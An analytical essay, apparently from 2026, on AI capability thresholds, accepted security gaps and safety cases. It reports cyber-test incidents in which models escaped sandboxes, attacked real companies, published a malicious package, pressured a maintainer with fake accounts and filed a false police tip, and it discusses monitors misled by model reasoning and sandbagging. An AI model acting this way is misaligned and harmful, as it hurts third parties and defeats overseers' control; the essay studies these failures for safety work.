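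Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, now superseded, came a little closer. While upgrading a model's safeguards, the company had to repeat its capability assessment "to confirm that further safeguards are not necessary", which meant checking whether the model had also passed a second, higher threshold. Anthropic also had to carry out a full reassessment when a model had about four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. A risk register reviewed once a year has no equivalent to the first trigger, which depends on how much the model has changed.

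Google uses the phrase "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which is close to the language of a risk register. But the phrase again refers to a model's overall risk, which an organisation can judge acceptable without listing the individual risks that contribute to it.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the framework's passages on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so he thought the document was not much of a commitment. The required level of confidence matters particularly for old gaps, because a company that needs to be only 80 per cent sure can leave far more of them unexamined than one that needs to be 99.9 per cent sure.

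Most companies in the industry have rules for reviewing their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, found 12 company policies with provisions for updating the policy. Nine covered how often to test models, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

In 2026, OpenAI changed the sandboxing and permissions for existing research systems, which somebody had presumably judged good enough before. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons for the changes: Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and an unreleased model had breached another company's systems. We cannot tell whether OpenAI would have made the changes without the breach. When it announced them, OpenAI also said that it was rewriting the framework.

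### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, AISI published an outside test of the same jump. Its staff had spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The network followed many recommended defence practices.

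The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that this simulated network, unlike earlier ones, was not built with a weak path for models to find. Its builders had either overlooked the weaknesses the models used or left them in place as harmless, which makes the test unusually relevant to accepted risk. The abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning that its designers had worked through how someone might attack it.

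| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulated networks before.

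Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to be luck. The formula that converts two success rates into a rise in capability gives no answer here, because the odds are zero at 0 per cent and infinite at 100 per cent. AISI knows that the models' capability rose past the level needed for Zero Energy, but can't tell from the success rates how far past.

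The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this extra access a head start and concludes that the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

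The absence of defenders matters most for an organisation with a live security team, but the low cost of each attempt partly makes up for it. If defenders stopped 98 attacks in 100, an attacker paying $168 per attempt would still spend only about $8,400 per success. This assumes that the attacker has a model of this strength without safeguards. It also assumes, generously to the attacker, that the defenders learn nothing from the first 49 failures.

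The set-up error is harder to weigh. It may have removed the hardest step, in which case the runs are weak evidence of what an attacker starting outside the network could do. But real networks have many set-up errors, and a capable attacker can exploit a team that assumes its network has none.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. OpenAI had already judged the first Astra model Critical by September and rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its launch in November, so the published test did not prompt those ratings. The test also covered a different part of the definition of Critical. OpenAI's browser trials covered zero-day exploits, while Zero Energy covered whole attacks on a hardened target.

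In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the centre advises organisations to reassess their cyber risk, expose less to the internet and patch within hours. OpenAI's framework could not have required this, because it binds only OpenAI. The company that detects a jump in capability is usually not one of the organisations with the old weaknesses, and a public warning is almost the only way for them to learn of it.

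### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company could instead set a limit on risk itself. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare the two approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A *risk threshold* specifies how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that a model add no more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The researchers consider risk thresholds more principled, since harm is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably.

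The difference matters for accepted gaps. Suppose 2,000 people a year try to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and a known gap in its filters lets one request in 1,000 through. About two people a year then get help. Suppose also that the company's limit is a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year.

| Chance that the model's help leads to catastrophe | Yearly risk from the gap | Within the limit? |
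|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | Yes |
| 0.5% | 1% | No |
| 1% | 2% | No |

The gap is the same size in every row. A risk threshold would require the company to deal with it in the second row, but a capability threshold might not if the next level begins at the ability in the third row. By then, the company would have to make its filters 20 times better to get back to its own limit, letting through only one request in 20,000.

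An estimate of how often an AI-assisted plot would succeed could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a company under pressure to release a model has a motive to choose a low estimate. A test score is harder to dispute. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates improve, and they think regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

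A capability threshold based on a risk estimate depends on the safeguards and the number of attackers assumed in that estimate. If either changes, the threshold should change too, even if the model stays the same.

### Acceptance and updates in the EU code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the two approaches. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match the code and California's law, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. The new document's table of contents follows the code's terms closely, with sections on "systemic risk acceptance determination" and on risk tiers for cyber offence and three other dangers.

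Signatories must write down in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Normally they define tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though a company can add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached, so a capability jump can force a company to add a new one. If OpenAI simply used High and Critical as its tiers for cyber offence, Astra would have reached both, and the company would need to define a tier above Critical.

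Signatories must also apply a *safety margin*. It has to allow for errors in testing, for people who get round the safeguards, and for later improvements in capability that could make the assessment out of date.

AISI's measurements suggest how large the margin might need to be. The institute estimates the length of the cyber tasks, in hours of expert work, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the new trend.

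Imagine a company that reassesses its models every six months and regards 40-hour tasks as dangerous. The highest result it can accept today is:

40 / 2^(6/8) = 24 hours, if ability doubles every eight months

40 / 2^(6/4.7) = 17 hours, if it doubles every 4.7 months

A model that could complete 20-hour tasks would have passed under the first estimate and failed under the second. A margin based on a trend cannot cover a jump that breaks it, so the code also needs rules for updates between scheduled reviews.

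Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become much less effective or a model's capabilities have changed materially. They must also update their report on a model when something undermines their reasons for calling its risk acceptable, even if the model has not crossed a capability threshold. Of the texts covered in this section, the code comes closest to requiring companies to reopen old decisions to accept a risk. This still depends on the company having recorded its reasons and on someone noticing when they no longer hold.

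### Coarse levels, saturated tests and step changes

A rating with only two levels records little detail. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, although the second broke into Zero Energy nearly three times as fast and at 40 per cent of the cost. The rating omits this difference, which would matter to an organisation that relies on attacks being slow or expensive. Google's tracked levels partly address the problem, while Anthropic addresses it by putting less weight on levels and more on reasoned reports. Neither approach produces a number that an outside team could copy into a risk register, though the published test results sometimes do.

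Tests also become too easy. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes how the newest models had saturated AISI's test suite by the spring of 2026. AISI responded by building harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, took five months of work, and the first Astra models to attempt it beat it every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

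A saturated test, one that every new model passes, can still show that these models have crossed a threshold and need strong safeguards. It is less useful for measuring how far past the threshold they are, and useless for setting the next one. Some harder tests are not yet saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved only 30 per cent of the medium challenges in Irregular's test on real systems, up from 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

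A more serious worry is that a model could cross a threshold without anyone realising. This was the central issue in the discussion of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached its lower biology level. It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher level, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the kind of tests used to judge this would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

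His doubt is hard to dismiss for biology. A cyber test can end with a working exploit, so testers can see success directly. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a team build a new pathogen, so the tests measure pieces of the task instead. If a model suddenly becomes able to do the last piece, its scores on the others may have given little warning, as with the sudden jump in complete exploits on ExploitBench. A model may also hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists sandbagging among the risks that OpenAI considers too poorly understood to track with firm thresholds.

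The timing of tests is another source of error. AISI found that a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. There was no new release to prompt a fresh assessment.

The companies' best response is to act before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 when it could not rule out the lower biology level, and in December 2025 OpenAI began to treat each new model as potentially High. Requiring a company to show that a model has not crossed the threshold is safer when tests are poor, but this approach depends on having the next level's safeguards ready. OpenAI's were not fully ready in August 2026. It recognised Astra's abilities in time to delay a release but too late to have developed the model under Critical safeguards.

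## Containment gaps exposed by more capable AI models

To find out whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, a company has to let it attack something. The targets are usually simulated computers with no connection to the outside world. Testers switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack, so safety depends almost entirely on the isolation. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that a model under test had entered a real company's systems.

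As with the byte leak, a small gap in these cases became serious once a capable model could reach it. But in most of Anthropic's cases, nobody had accepted the gap because nobody knew about it, and the models needed surprisingly little skill to use it.

### Tests that reached the real internet

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test through a zero-day and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts revealed nothing else as severe.

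Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, built all four tests. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise with a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's machine. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. The model downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It attacked the same company in four separate runs.

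Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. It then mistook real machines nearby on the network for other contestants' targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped after it recognised a real company's name.

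In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to give up eight times, but the quit command did not work. It then entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information.

In September, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to *recklessness*, meaning that the models would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It also found *biased reasoning*, in which the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

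One experiment measured this bias in Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the PyPI run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. They said yes for 79 per cent of the pieces. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real only three times, or after about 1 per cent of its actions.

The absence of concealment is reassuring, but the model's account of itself may still have been unreliable. When researchers paused the run and asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it acknowledged some harm 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time if they described the question as a private note.

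Less is known about the causes of the other companies' incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe incidents that Meta and Google confirmed. A break-in shows that the isolation failed and that the model could exploit the failure, but not whether the model recognised its target as real or whether anyone already knew about the gap.

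### Gap, ability and disposition

Each of Anthropic's incidents needed a configuration gap, a model able to use it and a disposition to carry on:

| Model | Configuration gap | Ability needed | Why the model carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Accidental internet access and a broken quit command | Basic intrusion | It could not quit, and treated outside machines as part of the exercise |
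| Opus 4.7 | Accidental internet access and a fictional target with a real company's name | Basic intrusion | It assumed it had permission |
| Mythos 5 | Accidental internet access | Basic techniques, sustained over many hours | It explained away signs that the internet was real |
| Research model | Accidental internet access and a target that shut down | Basic intrusion | It took real machines for other contestants' targets |

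In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Replays of the runs show why disposition should be considered separately. Researchers added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

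Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so further evidence of this did not change its behaviour, but information about permission did. In replays, it engaged with the real company's site 69 per cent of the time. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23 per cent, mostly read-only actions. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

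The research model probably stopped by luck. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. In July, Anthropic had cautiously treated the model's restraint as a sign that newer models behave better.

### What a weaker model would have done

According to Anthropic's reports, the models got into real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. The January incident also involved an early version of Opus 4.6, whose finished version was still poor at writing exploits. This suggests that a model could use this kind of gap well before the capability jump that Mythos Preview represented.

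The researchers also tested how willing different models were to do harm. One simulated exercise had no solution within the permitted area. A second set of tasks was impossible unless the model probed or broke out of its sandbox. The models appear roughly from oldest to newest:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
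| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

More capable models are not always more likely to try to leave the sandbox. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable of these models, never tried. Opus 4.6 took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often as Mythos 5 but tried to leave the sandbox nearly as often.

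The percentages don't reliably indicate how often such behaviour would occur in practice, because an automated tester was trying to provoke it and the models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct. The tests also provide little evidence about whether a weaker model could have completed the original attacks.

A less capable model probably could not have carried out the PyPI attack, though this is an inference. Mythos 5 took about 1,365 actions between reaching the internet and starting to publish the package. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of giving up or losing its way at each action would last that long about a quarter of the time. With a 1 per cent chance, it would last that long about once in a million attempts.

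Greater capability might have prevented one of the incidents. Opus 4.7 looked elsewhere only after taking more than 1,800 actions against its intended target, so a stronger model might have solved the exercise first. Greater capability would not have helped the research model or the early version of Opus 4.6, because their targets were no longer reachable.

### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

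Models were told to attack in the tests described in the July and September reports. Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered milder behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and called the impact minimal.

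The examples of unintended behaviour that Anthropic described in detail came from everyday tasks such as searching the web and collecting data, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

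The best-known case involved a police website in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on the police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

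This case required almost no ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places Haiku 4.5 among the company's small, fast models, and the task was to fill in a form. The gap was that a model could submit forms on live websites during a test. "Persistence" describes the case poorly, since the model seems to have met no obstacles. A weaker model that could operate a browser might well have done the same.

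### Which gaps somebody had accepted

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the accidental internet access until July. They had failed to check for it, rather than knowingly accepted the risk. A better risk register would have helped only if it had prompted someone to test the connection.

The clearest case of an accepted gap is a UK AISI cyber test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the institute deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)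 reports no real-world harm.

The institute reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge across several models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that 10 of them contained such actions. If Mythos 5's 43 runs are among the 122, the other models misbehaved in 1 run out of 79. The same gap then carried very different risks:

| Models | Chance of misconduct in one run | Chance of at least one case in ten runs |
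|---|---|---|
| Other models | 1.3% | 12% |
| Mythos 5 | 21% | 90% |

This assumes that runs are independent. A tester who had accepted internet access because of the other models' record would have needed to reconsider before testing Mythos 5. But the difference may be due more to disposition than ability. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked in simulations even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

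Anthropic had also accepted a possible weakness when it trained Mythos 5. It made two versions and trained one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for saying it could not complete them. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it.

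The decision was defensible at the time because the company also had weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy, but Anthropic now calls it a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of this training had a median biased-reasoning score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and the released model scored 4. Earlier system cards had described milder biased reasoning and recklessness, so the company knew about this weakness but underestimated how much damage it could do in a long attack on real systems.

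The Philadelphia case is harder to classify. Someone presumably chose to let the model use live web pages because the task required them. It is unclear whether anyone considered that the model might submit a false police report and judged the risk acceptable.

### Why late detection matters more as models get faster

A simple count shows how much a model can do before anyone intervenes:

unnoticed actions = actions per hour × hours unnoticed

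Opus 4.7 took 2,074 actions in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, and the runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which implies a rate of about 60 to 210 actions an hour. At 100 actions an hour, a reviewer who checks the logs after 12 hours is 1,200 actions behind. If the next model works three times as fast, the same reviewer is 3,600 actions behind and would have to check after four hours to be only 1,200 behind.

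How quickly someone needs to notice a problem depends on how soon it causes harm. Opus 4.7 took about 45 actions to get from discovering the real company to downloading all its users' email addresses. At 100 actions an hour, that would take 27 minutes, so an hourly check could easily have missed it. Mythos 5 took 1,365 actions before publication, which would take nearly 14 hours at the same rate, so an hourly check would have left plenty of time to stop it.

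The actual delays were far longer. The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July dated from April, so Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to find it. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. Each run ended within about a day and a half, so the rest of the delay did not lead to further actions in that run, but it left the gap open for other runs. The early version of Opus 4.6 had reached the internet by the same route the research model later used, so an alert in January might have prevented the later break-in.

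Sampling was unlikely to reveal the problem. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

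Even a monitor that read everything could have missed the PyPI attack. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.

The model needed only one action in Philadelphia, so its speed hardly mattered. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026). If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent much of that time on a false lead.

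### Changes at the companies and action by regulators

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of internet access. Before restarting them, it installed a monitor that checks for attempts to escape or to use the internet unexpectedly. When the monitor detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In later trials it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. If it works as well in practice, the number of unnoticed actions will fall close to zero, however fast the model is.

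The company also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to verify this before every test. It asked them to check that the exercise is solvable, because models look elsewhere for a solution when it isn't. Before testing begins, testers are also asked to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This last step seems especially useful because it tests the isolation with the model that will run inside it, rather than an older one.

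Testers should also tell the model which systems it may attack, though such instructions are not fully reliable. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits immediately before its next action, it stopped 90 per cent of the time, but this fell to 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Giving the model a way to abandon a broken task may be more dependable. When the research model was told it could do so without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

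After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This closes the gap but makes the evaluations less realistic, and a model that will work on the web eventually has to be tested there. The company is also changing its training, and has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. AISI no longer enables internet access by default and has strengthened its own sandboxing and monitoring.

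Regulators have moved more slowly. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a released model but not regulate the tests in which these break-ins happened.

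## Safety cases that rest on limited capability

A company that runs a model despite known gaps in its isolation needs a reason to think this is safe, which it can set out in a safety case. Often the reason is that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm. A jump in capability can then invalidate the safety case even if every safeguard still works as designed.

### The parts of a safety case

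Safety cases come from industries where an engineering failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Engineers are supposed to keep a system's safety case up to date from early design to decommissioning.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation with three main parts. A *claim* is a statement about the world, such as "this model performs poorly at finding vulnerabilities". An *argument* connects a broad claim to narrower ones. It might divide cyber risk into kinds of attack, or replace a claim about real attacks with a claim about test tasks. *Evidence*, such as a test score, supports the narrowest claims directly. Arguments also need *assumptions*, for example that the test tasks resemble real attacks.

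A *defeater* is a finding that would invalidate one of these steps. For example, if the model recognised the test and held back, its low score would be accurate but would no longer support the claim that it lacks the ability. Goemans and colleagues want developers to write down possible defeaters in advance.

Assumptions can have defeaters too. Staff assumed that certain cyber tests had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the tests access in all four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

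### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. The last column of the table adds what a capability jump would do to each:

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Effect of a capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | The argument fails once the model can do the task |
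| Control | The model could not cause a catastrophe with the existing safeguards | The argument weakens if the model gets better at evading them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves well | Any lapse in behaviour can do more damage |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe | The advisers may judge better, or mislead people better |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to turn to the other three, in the order shown, as models become more powerful.

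They break an inability argument into six premises:

1. A *red team*, a group of people who play the attacker, has worked out how users or the model could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on them.
4. The extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
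5. The model will go on failing throughout the period of use, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of plans.

Only premise 3 is a test result. Premises 5 and 6 are partly forecasts, and they can become false without a new model, for example if somebody writes better *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work through a long task. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could argue such advances will be small, or watch for them and reassess.

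They also tie the whole safety case to a *deployment window*, a fixed period of use. The developer must show that the chance of catastrophe during the window is below some limit, such as 0.1 per cent, and regulators must reassess the system before extending it. An accepted risk with an expiry date works the same way.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simpler version, which divides the inability claim into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model has not crossed any of them. Companies use capability thresholds in a similar way.

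### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. The table simplifies it:

| Step | Claim | Support | Relies on tests of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable risk | A judgement about what is acceptable | No |
| Risk areas | Cyber risk, weapons risk and the rest are each acceptable, and so is the total | Hazard analysis and outside assessments | Not directly |
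| Kinds of cyberattack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | The steps below for conventional attacks, monitoring for novel ones | Only for conventional attacks |
| Risk models | The model doesn't raise an attacker to a higher tier of skill in the easiest harmful scenarios | Earlier research and expert advice on which scenarios are easiest | Through the steps below |
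| Proxy tasks | The chosen tasks are good stand-ins for those scenarios | Expert advice or trials that set a human baseline | No |
| Evaluation | With the model's help, an attacker does worse on the tasks than someone in the next tier | Automated tests, or trials in which people use the model | Yes |

A *risk model* is a scenario with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The next tier of skill above the non-expert is a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer gives the AI capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, and compares the results with what an apprentice can do. If the results stay below the apprentice's level, the developer infers that the AI does not make the non-expert dangerous in this way.

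Testing the easiest scenarios saves a lot of work, because a model that cannot help with those presumably cannot help with harder ones. That inference is less reliable for AI than for people. In Irregular's test on real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the "hard" challenges than of the "medium" ones. The difference may be due to chance, but it may also be that what people consider difficult doesn't match what is difficult for a model.

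The second row of the table assumes that the total risk is acceptable, which the acceptability of each individual risk doesn't guarantee. Ten independent risks of 0.1 per cent each add up to about 1 per cent, ten times the limit in Clymer and colleagues' example.

The template's main claim, that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, no longer holds for newer models. OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical for cyber, so it could not make that claim about them. The template still suits weaker models, and developers can use its method for narrower claims.

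### Removing a claim from a small safety case

Suppose a company lets its staff use a model inside a container. The container runs on a server that still has the one-byte Linux leak, and the company has accepted this. Its safety case has one main line of support:

- Internal use of the model is safe, because the known isolation gap is tolerable.
- The gap is tolerable, because the model cannot build a working chain.
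- The model cannot build a working chain, because it failed every exploit test.

The evidence might resemble Claude Opus 4.7's results on ExploitBench, where the model got past the browser engine's sandbox on none of 41 flaws. The company then installs a model more like Mythos Preview, which got past it on 21. The leak and the container are the same as before, but the last line no longer holds. Nothing now supports the claim that the gap is tolerable, so the company has lost its reason for calling internal use safe.

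The company can try to rebuild the argument on its safeguards. Suppose the old model, if it tried to get out, had a 1 per cent chance of completing a chain, and monitoring would miss one attempt in five:

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% chance of an unnoticed escape

If the new model's chance is 80 per cent, the result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent. To get back to 0.2 per cent, monitoring would have to miss no more than one attempt in 400. This assumes the new model is no better than the old one at hiding from the monitor, which is optimistic.

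The company has probably accepted other gaps for related reasons, and each needs the same check:

| Accepted gap | Original reason | After the model can build chains |
|---|---|---|
| The one-byte leak | The model cannot combine it with another flaw | Repair it, or block dangerous actions before they run |
| Access to an internal software library | The model cannot turn the library into a way out | Only access limits and monitoring support this |
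| Staff read the logs the next morning | An exploit would take the model several days | The reason fails, so the company needs live monitoring |
| A password to a database of invented test data | The loss would not matter | Still acceptable, if the password opens nothing else |

The delay in reading the logs causes the most trouble because it is a gap in a safeguard. The company designed its monitoring for a slower model and now needs it to do far more. The password is the only gap the company can leave mostly alone, because its justification never depended on the model's ability.

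### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a real example of this kind of argument. The 186-page report came out on 14 August and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The section on misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) concludes from eight numbered claims that the risk of catastrophe was low.

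Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that staff rely on. This is an inability argument, and much of the rest of the argument depends on it. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is little to find, which is reasonable only if the models could not have hidden such misalignment.

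Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose reviewers start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is severely misaligned. If it is misaligned but cannot hide, they will notice 95 per cent of the time. When they find nothing, their suspicion should fall to:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.6%

If the model could hide well enough for them to notice only 20 per cent of the time, the same clean record would leave their suspicion at:

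(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8%

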